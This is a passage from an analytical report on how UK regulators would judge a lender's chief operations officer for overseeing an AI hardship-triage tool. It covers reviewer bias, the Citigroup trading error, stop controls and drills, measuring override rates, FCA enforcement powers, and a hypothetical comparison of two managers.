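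A reviewer who sees only "routine request, 97% confidence" has no basis for disagreeing. They also need to see the borrower's message. Hiding the tool's answer in some cases until the reviewer has reached their own may help, so that they don't start by looking for reasons to agree.

An adviser who used to sort 50 messages a day may lose the skill after a year of approving the tool's choices. The lender could have each adviser sort some messages by hand every week, which would also keep the manual fallback usable.

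Firms often penalise overrides without meaning to. If an adviser can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, and the team has a target of 30 cases an hour, each override puts the adviser behind. A duty manager who stops the agent over a false alarm and then spends Monday explaining the backlog is also being penalised. If the chief operations officer wants staff to use the stop control, the response to the first false alarm will probably matter more than the wording of the policy.

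### The FCA's warnings about human review

The FCA warned in its October 2026 examples that adding a human reviewer does not automatically reduce risk, according to Lewis Silkin. Review can become a box-ticking exercise. Firms can also rely on it so heavily that they are falsely reassured while faults in the model or its governance remain. The National Law Review lists meaningful human oversight among the FCA's examples of good practice.

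According to Mondaq, the FCA thinks a firm that depends too much on people stepping in should consider changing the model or how it is deployed. Suppose staff correct the same mistake about bereaved borrowers 30 times a week. The review is working, but staff may miss some of these mistakes in a week when half the team is on leave. A rule that sends these borrowers' messages straight to staff would be more dependable.

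False comfort can also affect other decisions. A manager may approve a tool with a higher error rate because staff will check its output, while the staff may check less carefully because they assume a tool the firm approved must be reliable.

### Experiments on people who oversee AI

A review step can suffer from both automation bias, where people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and algorithm aversion, where they tend to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

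In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants" for jobs and loans, and had them do timed sums and play a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

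Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some 460 did this alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no less likely to follow the generic model than the fair one. Those who chose without a model tended to favour women, whereas those with the generic model favoured men. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Warning people that the tool was biased was therefore not enough to keep the bias out of their decisions.

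However, these professionals often didn't follow the advice. Even when the model graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The two findings are compatible because advice can shift the average of many choices even if each person often ignores it. A firm whose staff rejected almost half of a tool's recommendations might conclude that oversight was strong, even though the tool's bias could still be affecting decisions.

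The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants wanted better guidance on when to override. They also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Written guidance on when to override the tool would therefore help the lender's advisers, especially if it stated that the lender wants vulnerable borrowers to reach a person even when that costs more.

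The experiment is limited evidence about a lender because the professionals earned only about €4 to €6 on average from their choices and compared short tables of characteristics rather than real applications.

A newer experiment at the University of Washington points more towards automation bias. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes four trials. In each, participants picked three of five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, but their names and affiliations signalled race. Participants had no AI advice in the first trial, and neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice in the others. The researchers simulated the advice to control how biased it was. The headline figure in TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* apparently comes from the same experiment.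 TechRepublic calls the participants recruiters, but HRD does not, so the figure may not describe professionals.

The gap between 55% and 90% may come from differences in how the studies were designed. In Washington the qualified candidates were equal on paper, so nothing in the file contradicted the tool. In the European experiment the applicants differed, and the professionals had stated their own preferences beforehand. If the design does explain the gap, reviewers are most likely to go along with a tool when the case gives them no reason to object. That would be a problem for the lender, because a message that mentions a death in passing looks routine until someone reads it closely.

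### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A trading error at Citigroup's London broker-dealer shows how a review step can fail under pressure. A person made the mistake and dismissed warnings from automated systems, which then carried out the mistaken trade. The error did not involve a modern AI model.

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's notice of May 2024, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for value. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that should have shown the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected.

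A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were "soft" warnings that a trader could override. One of them should have shown the total value, but showed only a message that the system could not find it because market data was missing. The trader could click either "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without reading the list. A final confirmation box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

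Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value. Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, had already removed $248 billion. Further controls rejected $7 billion and suspended $163 billion after the orders had begun to execute. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges in about 14 minutes, at a loss of $48 million, and several European indices fell sharply for a few minutes.

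The staff who were meant to notice the problem missed it. The desk that normally monitored these orders had handed over to another desk at 08:48 because of staff leave, eight minutes before the order went in. The covering desk did not escalate 284 alerts, and was phoning around the firm to find out why the market had dropped. Another team had a filter that, according to the PRA, removed 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader was the first to see that something was wrong, at 09:07, but needed several attempts to cancel the order, which stopped at 09:10:30. At the average rate of selling, about $350 million of unwanted sales went through in those last three and a half minutes.

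The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in all, after 30% discounts for settling. Both regulators criticised the pop-up, which the PRA wrote that traders could easily "click through". They also criticised the lack of a hard block on a basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the London business added its own 11 days after the error.

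The lender could easily build a similar pop-up. Suppose its agent presents 50 payment breaks on one screen with a button marked "Approve all", and a warning about a missing document appears beside number 37. The log would record that a named adviser approved every break. A safer design would let advisers approve ordinary breaks together but require them to open each one that carries a warning. It would also block any break longer than the lender's maximum.

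### Stop controls in algorithmic trading

Trading firms have to meet more specific requirements than lenders that use AI. The PRA's rules on algorithmic trading require suitable limits that prevent erroneous orders, and systems that the firm has fully tested and properly monitors. A technical standard known as RTS 6, which the UK inherited from EU law, goes into more detail and includes a "kill functionality". Its main requirements have fairly natural equivalents for the lender's agent:

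| In algorithmic trading | For the lender's agent |
| --- | --- |
| Limits block orders above a set price, value or volume before they reach the market | The agent cannot grant a break of more than three months |
| The firm can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders | One control stops the agent and cancels every action still in a queue |
| Monitoring systems raise alerts within five seconds of an event | The duty manager gets an alert at once, not in the next morning's report |
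| Compliance staff can always reach someone with access to the kill control | Someone who can stop the agent is on call whenever it is working |
| The firm can shut an algorithm down without causing disorder in the market | Messages wait for staff instead of defaulting to the automated route |

The UK has no such list for AI tools in lending. But the trading rules show that a stop control for fast automated systems is an established idea, so a manager who bought an agent without one could hardly say the need for it was unforeseeable. According to rationals, Breeden has gone further, suggesting that regulators look at circuit breakers or kill switches that could stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

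A kill control in trading cancels orders that have not yet gone through, but it could not have reversed the $1.4 billion of share sales that Citigroup had already completed. Stopping the lender's agent likewise would not undo payment breaks it had already granted, so the lender would also need a way to find and reverse them. Because a full stop would leave borrowers waiting, the lender might want a partial one, in which the agent can no longer grant breaks but still acknowledges messages and puts the most urgent ones at the front of the queue for staff.

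### Why a 1% override rate proves little

A firm that wants to show that its reviewers are paying attention will often report how many recommendations they reject. Suppose the lender's advisers review 1,000 payment breaks that the agent has recommended. Fifty of the recommendations are wrong. The advisers override ten, and are right to do so in eight of those cases:

| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
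| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Right recommendations | 948 | 2 | 950 |
| All | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |

Advisers overrode the tool in 1% of cases, and eight of their ten overrides were correct. But they caught only 8 of the tool's 50 errors, or 16%, and the other 84% went through. The first two figures can make the tool and its oversight look better than they were.

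The advisers also turned two correct recommendations into wrong decisions. Assuming they dealt with the eight errors properly, 44 of the 1,000 borrowers still got the wrong result, compared with 50 without any review. At five minutes a case, the lender used 83 hours of staff time to reduce the number of errors by six.

An excellent review could produce the same 1% override rate. If only ten of the recommendations had been wrong and the advisers had caught eight of them, they would have stopped 80% of the errors. The override rate cannot distinguish the two cases, because it depends on the quality of the tool as well as the attention of the staff.

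The override rate is more useful when compared with the tool's known error rate. If tests show that 5% of recommendations are wrong and staff override 1%, staff must be accepting at least four in five of the errors, even if every override is correct. The chief operations officer can work that out from two figures the lender should already have. To measure the share of errors that staff actually catch, the lender has to know which recommendations were wrong. It can either have experts recheck a sample of the accepted recommendations or plant errors itself.

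### Planted errors

The lender can test its advisers as it would an automated monitor, by mixing recommendations it knows are wrong with the real ones. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags. For the hardship team, a planted recommendation might be a six-month payment break for an invented borrower whose letter shows that she needs a debt adviser instead.

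If the lender plants 40 such cases over a month and the advisers catch 30, the catch rate is 75%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. Even a test this small would reveal advisers as inattentive as those in the example above, because they would catch only six or seven cases.

The planted cases should resemble the errors the tool actually makes. If they are all absurd, such as a payment break for someone with no loan, advisers could have a high catch rate and still miss subtler mistakes. The lender also needs several cases of each important kind of error, because advisers who catch every missing document may still miss deaths mentioned in passing. It should count wrong overrides as well, because a team could otherwise catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

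Staff should know that the lender plants errors, but not which cases contain them. If there are too many planted errors, advisers will be more alert than in normal work, and their review will look more effective than it is. The system must prevent a planted case from triggering a real payment or letter. The lender would do better not to use individual scores for discipline, since an adviser who fears being caught out will start rejecting anything unusual.

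### Reviewer timing

The lender's system probably already records when an adviser opens and approves each case. If a typical case takes three minutes to read and half the approvals come within nine seconds, most of those advisers cannot have read what they approved.

A firm may be able to calculate, before anyone looks at the records, that reviewers have too little time for each case. Reviewing 1,000 cases a week at three minutes each takes 50 hours. If the team has only ten hours, each case gets 36 seconds. The chief operations officer can check this before launch, when the firm can still hire more reviewers or send them fewer cases.

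At Citigroup, a check of the timing would have shown that the trader could not have read all the warnings. The pop-up appeared at 08:56 and the first orders reached the trading system at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most about 40 seconds on the 711 warnings and the confirmation box. Reading the warnings at one per second would have taken almost 12 minutes.

Long review times are weaker evidence, because an adviser may have left the case open while doing something else. If the lender sets a minimum time, advisers will learn to wait before clicking. The lender would learn more by also recording whether advisers opened the borrower's letter, and by comparing review times for cases where they caught a planted error with times for cases where they missed one. If advisers spent four minutes on a case and still missed the error, they probably lacked the skill or information to spot it, and more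 time would not help.

### Stop drills

In a stop drill, someone tells the duty manager that the agent has gone wrong and the manager has to stop it for real. The lender should hold some drills at awkward times, since Citigroup's error came on a bank holiday just after a handover. An evening drill might go like this:

| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 19:00 | The organiser reports that the agent is granting breaks without proof of income |
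| 19:09 | The duty manager finds the instructions for stopping it |
| 19:21 | The manager's login fails, and the manager calls the help desk |
| 19:46 | The agent stops |
| 19:58 | The last of 12 breaks already in the payment system's queue takes effect |

At a cap of 60 breaks an hour, the agent could have granted 46 before it stopped. A duty manager could suspend the agent at any time, as the policy stated, but doing so took three quarters of an hour and did not cancel the queue. The lender can fix the login the next day, but may need the vendor to fix the queue.

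The drill should run long enough to test the fallback. If the hardship tool stays off for half a working day, about 1,000 messages arrive. Ten trained staff, spending five minutes on each, can read 480 in those four hours, which leaves 520 people waiting. To avoid harming them, the lender could hold this part of the drill on a quiet day with extra staff on standby. It should also check whether the staff sort the messages correctly, since some may not have done this for a year.

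The chief operations officer should ask for the times and the backlog, not just confirmation that the drill took place. The lender should repeat the drill after a change of vendor, shift pattern or login system, because any of these can disable a stop control that worked last time.

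## How a regulator would test the evidence

Most of the lender's records about the hardship tool, including its drill times, will probably stay inside the firm. But if the tool harms enough people, the FCA can demand the records. The chief operations officer will then have to explain old decisions to people who already know how they turned out.

The powers described here come mostly from the Financial Services and Markets Act, which gives the FCA and the PRA similar powers. The FCA would normally lead on a failure that harmed borrowers.

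### Routine supervision

Supervisors begin with general questions. Since February 2026 the FCA has published an annual priorities report for each sector, replacing more than 40 letters to groups of firms. According to RegTech Analyst's *How the FCA’s 2026 rules affect AI and communications*, AI features prominently in these reports, and the FCA expects boards and senior managers to act on them where necessary. At a routine meeting, a supervisor might ask the chief operations officer what the lender changed after reading its sector's report, who is responsible for the hardship tool and what the latest monitoring showed. The conduct rules require the officer to be open and cooperative even though nobody is under investigation at this point, so a misleading answer could itself be a breach.

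If the supervisor wants documents, the FCA can formally request them from the lender under section 165 of the Act and set a deadline. It might ask for the test results, the approval record and six months of weekly reports. The officer would probably have to check the lender's written explanation of these papers. This check deserves care because investigators may later compare the explanation with the emails.

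The FCA also puts the same questions to many firms at once, in a thematic or multi-firm review. It published one on 2 September 2026 about the most capable AI models and cyber resilience. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* notes that the review set no new expectations, but quotes a compliance manager's view that the regulators are building a detailed picture of good and poor practice. That picture could matter in a later case, because the FCA has to show what a competent manager would have done at the time. It could also help a manager if it showed that hardly any firms were taking the step the FCA says the manager should have taken.

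According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), when the FCA examined firms' assessments of their own operational resilience, the areas it said needed improvement included approval and review trails, owners and target dates for remedial work, and evidence of input from risk, compliance or internal audit. The chief operations officer could check the hardship tool's file for the same gaps in an hour.

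The FCA may first hear of a failure through an incident report. Mondaq's *Operational Resilience* describes the reporting rules that start on 18 March 2027. Larger firms will have to send a first notice within 24 hours of deciding that an incident is reportable, and a final one within 30 working days of resolving it. To count as an incident, a failure has to disrupt a service to customers or compromise their data. A tool that runs normally but misdirects people may not meet either condition. Firms will not have to report near misses, but the lender would still have a general duty to tell the FCA about serious problems.

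### A skilled person's report

If the FCA doubts the lender's own account, it can use section 166 to require a report from an outside "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The FCA either approves the lender's choice or appoints the skilled person itself, and the lender pays.

For the hardship tool, the skilled person might take three months of stored messages, have independent staff decide where each should have gone, and compare the results with the tool's decisions. They would probably interview the chief operations officer about who approved the tool and which reports the officer received. The Act also requires anyone who has provided relevant services to the lender to give reasonable help, so the vendor could not simply refuse to answer.

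The report covers the lender's systems and does not determine whether the officer is culpable, but the FCA can use it to decide whether to investigate. If the officer can see a draft, they should correct factual errors then, because readers will tend to treat the final version as settled.

### Investigation and interviews

The FCA can appoint investigators when it suspects misconduct by a firm or an individual, and it normally tells the person under investigation in writing. The investigators can require the chief operations officer to produce documents and attend an interview. The officer may withhold confidential legal advice but cannot refuse to answer a question on the grounds that the answer would be damaging. The FCA can use the answers in a disciplinary case, though prosecutors generally cannot use them against the officer in a criminal case. A court can treat a refusal to comply without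 a reasonable excuse as contempt.

Investigators would ask much narrower questions than a supervisor would. They might show the officer an email and ask when the officer read it, what they took it to mean, whom they called and what changed as a result. "I would have raised it with the team" is a poor answer because it doesn't describe anything the officer did, whereas "I asked the head of customer operations that afternoon, and this is the reply" gives a specific action and a record of it.

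It is a crime to falsify or destroy relevant documents while knowing or suspecting that an investigation is likely, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. A manager who cannot find an approval record should therefore say so. They can write down what they remember, provided they date the note with the day they write it.

Dishonesty also makes the regulatory outcome worse. In September 2026 the FCA fined Jeffrey Dawkins, former chief executive of Vector Wealth, £269,333 and banned him for acting as a paid front for a disqualified director. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Regulatory Fronting, Change In Control And The SMCR* (2026) explains that misleading the FCA counted against him twice, in the assessment of seriousness and as an aggravating factor. The law firm also concludes that managers have to answer for what is in their statement of responsibilities even if they understand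 it poorly.

### Notices, sanctions and the Tribunal

The chief operations officer can settle with the FCA, which cuts the fine by 30% if they do so early enough. Otherwise the FCA issues a warning notice with its proposed action and reasons, and the officer has at least 14 days to reply. The Regulatory Decisions Committee, whose members took no part in the investigation, decides contested cases. If it finds against the officer, the FCA issues a decision notice, and the officer has 28 days to refer the case to the Upper Tribunal. The FCA issues a final notice if the officer does not refer the case, or once the Tribunal proceedings are over.

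The Tribunal can consider evidence that the FCA never had. It decides for itself what fine, if any, is appropriate, but it can only dismiss a challenge to a ban or send the matter back to the FCA. In August 2026, the FCA announced that the Tribunal had upheld its bans on Richard Fenech and Heather Dunne, who had been involved in pension transfer advice, but reduced their fines.

The FCA can fine or suspend a senior manager, and it can also withdraw their approval and ban them from the industry if they are not fit and proper. That test covers competence as well as honesty. Mishcon de Reya's *FCA Bans Senior Manager* (2026) describes the ban on Howard Roland Duckett of the debt management firm Beauforce. The High Court disqualified him as a company director in November 2020, after he lied under oath. The Tribunal struck out his challenge to the FCA in October 2025, and the FCA issued its final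 notice in August 2026. Duckett's failure to tell the FCA about the disqualification probably lengthened the process, but an honest manager may also have to explain events from several years earlier.

### Whether anyone has been sanctioned over an AI tool

Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found no case of the FCA or the PRA sanctioning a senior manager over an AI tool. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* also says that no enforcement case has set a precedent on overseeing AI.

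This does not show that the regulators are satisfied. The FCA seldom names people it is investigating, and cases are slow. The PRA fined Carlos Abarca five years after TSB's failed migration. Cases about reasonable steps are also rare in any field. When the PRA fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808, JD Supra counted only three successful conduct-rule cases against senior managers since 2016, two of them about reasonable steps. Macfarlanes point out that the PRA held him to a higher standard because he was chief executive, so a chief operations officer might face a slightly less strict test.

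The FCA also seems to be intervening earlier. It took formal action against only two firms and eight individuals over the summer of 2026. Global Relay's *Why the City's enforcement drop signals stronger supervision, not leniency* reports that Simon Morris, a partner at the law firm CMS, believes the FCA has moved away from costly enforcement after a firm collapses. If Morris is right, most managers will have to defend their AI tools to a supervisor rather than the Tribunal.

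The first AI case may well involve failures like the hardship tool's. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) identifies a risk of enforcement where AI unfairly disadvantages certain groups of customers, and where no senior manager is clearly responsible for it.

### What makes a record convincing

Judges tend to trust documents from the time more than later memories. In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), a commercial case, Mr Justice Leggatt warned that people rewrite their memories without knowing it, especially while preparing for a trial. Other judges have since cautioned against treating this preference for documents as a rule, and the Tribunal can believe a convincing witness. But a manager who claims to have always checked the weekly figures is unlikely to persuade many people if the system shows that nobody opened the August reports.

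A later reconstruction can still be strong evidence if it relies on records rather than memory. If the lender has kept each message, decision and version number, an expert could show in 2030 exactly whom the tool misdirected in 2027. The emails would still matter, because those records would not show what the officer knew about the misdirection.

Records from the time can be wrong too. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) notes that firms now use AI to investigate cyber attacks, and warns that its output can contain errors and that "early accounts tend to harden into the record". Minutes written by an AI assistant have the same weakness. The assistant might record the officer's pointed question as "members discussed the report", and unless someone corrects the minutes, the best evidence of challenge will be lost.

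Minutes that say "The committee received the AI report and noted its contents" prove little more than that the officer attended. More useful minutes would record that the officer asked why only 240 bereaved borrowers had reached staff, against the usual 300, and that the head of customer operations would have 200 messages reread by Friday. A&O Shearman say that minutes, notes and emails help most when they show managers critically questioning the figures and responding in time. However, a recorded question can hurt a manager who did not follow it up, because it proves that they were worried. An investigator would ask for evidence that the messages were reread by Friday.

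A manager's response to a warning usually matters most. The FCA's new guidance on bullying and other workplace misconduct, in force since 1 September 2026, does not concern AI but is a useful analogy. Mondaq's *The New FCA Non-Financial Misconduct Rules* explains that managers may be at fault if they fail to intervene when they knew, or should reasonably have known, about the problem. The FCA would not hold them responsible if they could not reasonably have known or had no authority to act. For an AI tool, investigators would similarly work out who received each warning, when, and whether that person could have stopped the tool. A manager could easily justify taking two days to check whether a complaint was typical, but would struggle to justify waiting five weeks for a committee.

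### The objection that this rewards paperwork

A sceptical manager might say that the system favours whoever writes the most down. Someone at a small lender could phone the vendor, spend a weekend rereading messages and fix the fault, but have no record of it, while a careless executive at a large bank has a secretary, a consultant and a 60-page policy. AI has made this worse, since a chatbot can produce an impressive risk assessment in a minute whether or not anyone has assessed the risk.

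Policies, and to some extent minutes, are weak evidence because a manager can write them just to satisfy a regulator. Drills, system logs and decisions that changed are harder to fake. To fake a stop drill, a manager would have to invent matching entries in the agent's log, the payment queue and the help desk's records, and rely on everyone who was on duty to give the same account. Postponing a launch because of a bad test result costs the firm a month's savings, which few managers would give up just to improve a file.

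Drills are also useful in themselves. Financial Institutions News' *FCA publishes good practice examples from Cyber Coordination Group* reports that sustained involvement in exercises materially improves senior managers' decisions during live incidents.

Regulators increasingly want proof that controls work in practice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *From Principles To Practice* (2026). In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework on 4 November 2026 for examiners who assess banks' generative AI and AI agents. The framework creates no new requirements. It covers testing controls, keeping records that can reconstruct an AI tool's significant actions, and having procedures to suspend the tool or reverse what it did, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

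A policy is especially poor evidence that staff can override a tool. Crick (2026) argues in *Human rights in the loop* that claims of meaningful oversight need evidence. An investigator could ask the duty managers whether they can override the tool, and check whether any of them has ever stopped it.

Firms can still set up drills to make themselves look good. If the lender holds every drill at 10am on a quiet Tuesday and warns the duty manager beforehand, the log will be genuine but weak evidence. The investigator should ask who knew about each drill in advance.

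The manager at the small lender needs only a small file. A two-line email to the vendor confirming what it said on the phone, and a spreadsheet of the messages reread that weekend, would take ten minutes and would be better evidence than a long memo written after the first complaint.

### The November 2026 consultation on cyber resilience

On 19 November 2026 the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England published joint draft guidance on managing cyber risk, with comments due by 26 February 2027. The guidance would add no new rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026) explains that it would cover banks, insurers, financial market infrastructure such as clearing houses, and firms regulated only by the FCA if they are subject to the operational resilience rules. A small consumer lender would probably fall outside it,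 though the regulators encourage such firms to use it.

Two papers on "effective practices" accompany the draft, one on AI and one on quantum computing. Neither sets supervisory expectations, and the regulators plan to update both as the technology changes. According to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026), the AI paper warns that attackers may now exploit a software flaw within hours or days. Firms may use AI to find their own weaknesses, but should validate its output because it can give different answers to the same question. Human oversight must be "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes", and boards should seek assurance that controls are well designed and will work during an incident.

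The draft guidance is more likely than either paper to affect a senior manager's liability. A&O Shearman report that the regulators intend to use it when they supervise and enforce the existing rules, and expect it to become a reference point for whether managers took reasonable steps. Under the guidance, regulators would expect boards to see figures on matters such as unpatched flaws and suppliers' cyber risks. Firms would also need to settle who can take decisions during an incident while the facts are still unclear. Once the guidance is final, a chief operations officer at a firm it covers would need a good reason for never having asked for those figures.

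Suppose that on a Friday evening someone finds a flaw in the software behind the lender's web form. Taking the form offline would stop borrowers from asking for help, and leaving it up might expose their data. Either choice could be reasonable. A&O Shearman observe that any later review starts from a bad outcome. A note made that night of what the officer knew, what they asked and why they chose one risk over the other would help protect them from being judged with hindsight.

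The guidance is about cyber risk, so it applies more to hidden instructions in an attachment than to a tool that simply misinterprets borrowers. The FCA could not treat the AI paper as a rule for lending tools. But supervisors who have started asking whether oversight can change outcomes in cyber security will probably ask the same about the hardship tool.

### Two managers and one six-week failure

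The following case is hypothetical, and the verdict is reasoning from the rules, not precedent.

Two similar lenders use the same hardship tool. A charity begins advising people with abusive partners to ask their lender for a "safe call", a phrase that will mean nothing to a partner who reads their messages. The tool treats this as an ordinary callback request. At each lender, it sends 20 such borrowers a week down the automated route, where the reply may go to an email account the partner can read. This lasts for six weeks and affects 120 people at each lender.

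Shah and Reid are the two chief operations officers. Assume that both lenders breached the Consumer Duty and that each officer was responsible for the tool. Their files look like this:

| | Shah | Reid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | Her notes from reading 40 misrouted messages with the hardship team. No training certificate. | A certificate from a two-day AI course. In interview, he cannot say which borrowers the tool serves badly. |
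| Failure modes | A test on 200 old messages about abuse, with three misrouted. New wording is on her list of risks. | A register of 85 risks from a consultant's template. No tests by type of borrower. |
| Approval | One page, dated before launch, with limits. The chief risk officer's signature is missing. | Nine signatures, all dated five weeks after launch. |
| Monitoring | Staff reread 100 random automated messages a week, but missed one week two months before the fault. They find the first "safe call" message in week six. | A monthly dashboard of overall accuracy, green throughout. A staff warning about the phrase reaches him at the start of week three, and the committee "notes" it in week five. |
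| Override | Two drills, the second much faster after staff fixed a login. In week six, the duty manager sends all "safe call" messages to staff within an hour. | A policy that lets any duty manager suspend the tool. In week four one asks to, and Reid tells her to wait for the committee. |

Reid's file is thicker, but the warning in week three would probably decide the case against him. The hardship team leader had forwarded the charity's advice and asked whether the tool recognised the phrase. Someone could have found out in five minutes by typing the phrase into the tool. Adding a rule to send those messages to staff would have taken little longer. The tool had misdirected 40 people by the time of the warning, and it misdirected another 80 while Reid waited. The duty of responsibility covers a breach that continues, and Reid had the information and the authority to stop this one.

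Reid could argue that the warning was only a question and that he sent it to the proper committee. That would be a fair answer to a warning about a slow form, but it is a poor one here because a reply might put someone in danger and his own policy allowed the tool to be suspended without a committee. His refusal in week four weakens his answer further, because it shows that the override was not available in practice.

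The missing tests and late approval are serious failings, but they contributed less to what went wrong in these six weeks. Nobody was using the phrase when the tool launched, so testing the tool on old messages would not have revealed the fault. The FCA could still use these failings to argue that Reid did not control his part of the business effectively. The green dashboard is almost no evidence either way, because 20 errors in 10,000 messages would lower overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

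Most of the gaps in Shah's file would not matter legally. A training certificate would not have helped any borrower, and an email from the chief risk officer could replace the missing signature. The check that staff missed was due before the fault began, so it could not have caught the fault. If they had missed the week-three check instead, the lender would have lost a 22% chance of finding an example of the fault, and the FCA might reasonably have asked why the check was missed.

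The FCA's best argument against Shah would be that her checks were too small. She checked 100 messages a week, which left a 29% chance of finding no examples in the first five weeks. Checking 500 a week would have given a 71% chance of finding one in the first week, but would have taken 42 hours of staff time every week. A competent manager might have chosen either number, particularly if, like Shah, they had tested the group beforehand. As in John Pottage's case, it would not be enough for the FCA to show that another manager might have done better.

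Suppose the charity had also emailed Shah's lender in week two, and the message had sat unread in the press office's inbox. The FCA could argue that Shah should have known. That argument would be strong if the lender had lost warnings that way before and she had done nothing about it. Otherwise, responsibility for the failure would more naturally fall on the lender or whoever ran the inbox.

On these facts, the FCA would probably have a good case against Reid but not against Shah, though it could still act against her employer. The FCA's penalty policy starts from a percentage of the person's income, which rises with seriousness from 0% to 40%. If Reid earned £250,000 and the FCA chose 20%, he would face a fine of £50,000 before any adjustments, or £35,000 if he settled early. FCA rules would not let the lender pay the fine for him. A ban seems unlikely for one bad decision, unless he had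 later changed the minutes.

The verdict on Reid might have been different if he had ordered a test of the phrase on the day the warning arrived. His tests and approval record would still have been poor, and the FCA might well have told the lender to fix them. But the tool would have misdirected about 40 people instead of 120, and Reid could have shown that he stopped the fault as soon as he heard of it.

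## Whether the standard is clear enough to be fair

Shah could not have looked up whether to reread 100 messages a week or 500, and no UK rule set how many days Reid had to act on a warning. Some critics think it is unfair to hold managers personally liable under a standard that leaves this much open, and that the uncertainty keeps firms from using AI where it would help. The regulators reply that a more detailed standard would soon be out of date and would encourage managers to do no more than it listed.

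### What the Treasury Committee asked for

The House of Commons Treasury Committee published its report on AI in financial services on 20 January 2026. According to Linklaters (2026), the committee recommended that the FCA give comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how its consumer protection and individual accountability rules apply to AI. The guidance was to cover the level of assurance expected of senior managers. The law firm HFW notes that the committee has no power to impose legal obligations, so the FCA was free to decline.

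The committee was mainly worried about the public. Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* reports the committee's view that people were exposed to potentially serious harm because regulators were "not doing enough". Managers who want guidance are often worried about themselves, so they and the committee can ask for the same document but want different things in it. For example, guidance that required much more testing would protect borrowers but make the chief operations officer's job harder.

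Set out in steps, the managers' case is:

1. People should be able to find out in advance what the law requires of them.
2. The reasonable steps standard does not tell senior managers what it requires for AI tools.
3. Managers therefore risk punishment for falling short of a standard they could not have known.
4. To avoid that risk, they keep useful tools out of their firms.

### How much certainty the law owes people

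Almost everyone agrees that people should be able to know the law in advance. Lord Bingham, a former senior law lord, made this the first of his principles of the rule of law, but added "so far as possible". Much of the law is open-textured, including the rules on negligence and careless driving.

In *Cantoni v France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights considered how much certainty a business manager can expect from the law. Cantoni ran a supermarket and was convicted of selling products that only pharmacists could sell, under a definition of "medicinal product" that he said was too vague. The court rejected his argument, holding that a law can be foreseeable even if a person needs legal advice to apply it, and that professionals can be expected to take special care in assessing the risks of their work.

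A senior manager at a bank fits that description well. They are paid partly to make such judgements, usually have a compliance department, and agreed to take the role. The director of a ten-person credit broker has less help, so the same vague standard is harder on them.

### What the standard leaves open

Paul Loftus, general counsel of the wealth manager St James's Place, says in *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?* that the law is usually clear about who is responsible when an automated system harms a customer. He says it is less clear how that person discharges the responsibility when the system's outputs vary with each interaction and it works faster than any oversight team.

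Similarly, the FCA reported in September 2025 that firms responding to its plans for AI Live Testing saw a lack of guidance on how to apply and measure key AI principles. Addleshaw Goddard counts five bodies that had produced material on AI in financial services within 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal tools, but a manager could read all of it and still not know how many messages to check.

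The uncertainty is mostly about amounts. The existing texts make it fairly clear that a manager should test a tool before launch, monitor it, question the vendor and act on warnings. They do not specify how large the test should be, how often to repeat it or what error rate is acceptable. Reid did not need new guidance to know he should check whether the tool recognised "safe call". Shah might have benefited from new guidance, because she had to choose a sample size and could have defended several.

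So the claim that managers cannot know what the standard requires is too strong. They can know what it requires in most of the cases where a failure is likely to lead to a fine, although they cannot for many of the decisions that a careful manager finds difficult.

### Whether the risk to managers is unfair

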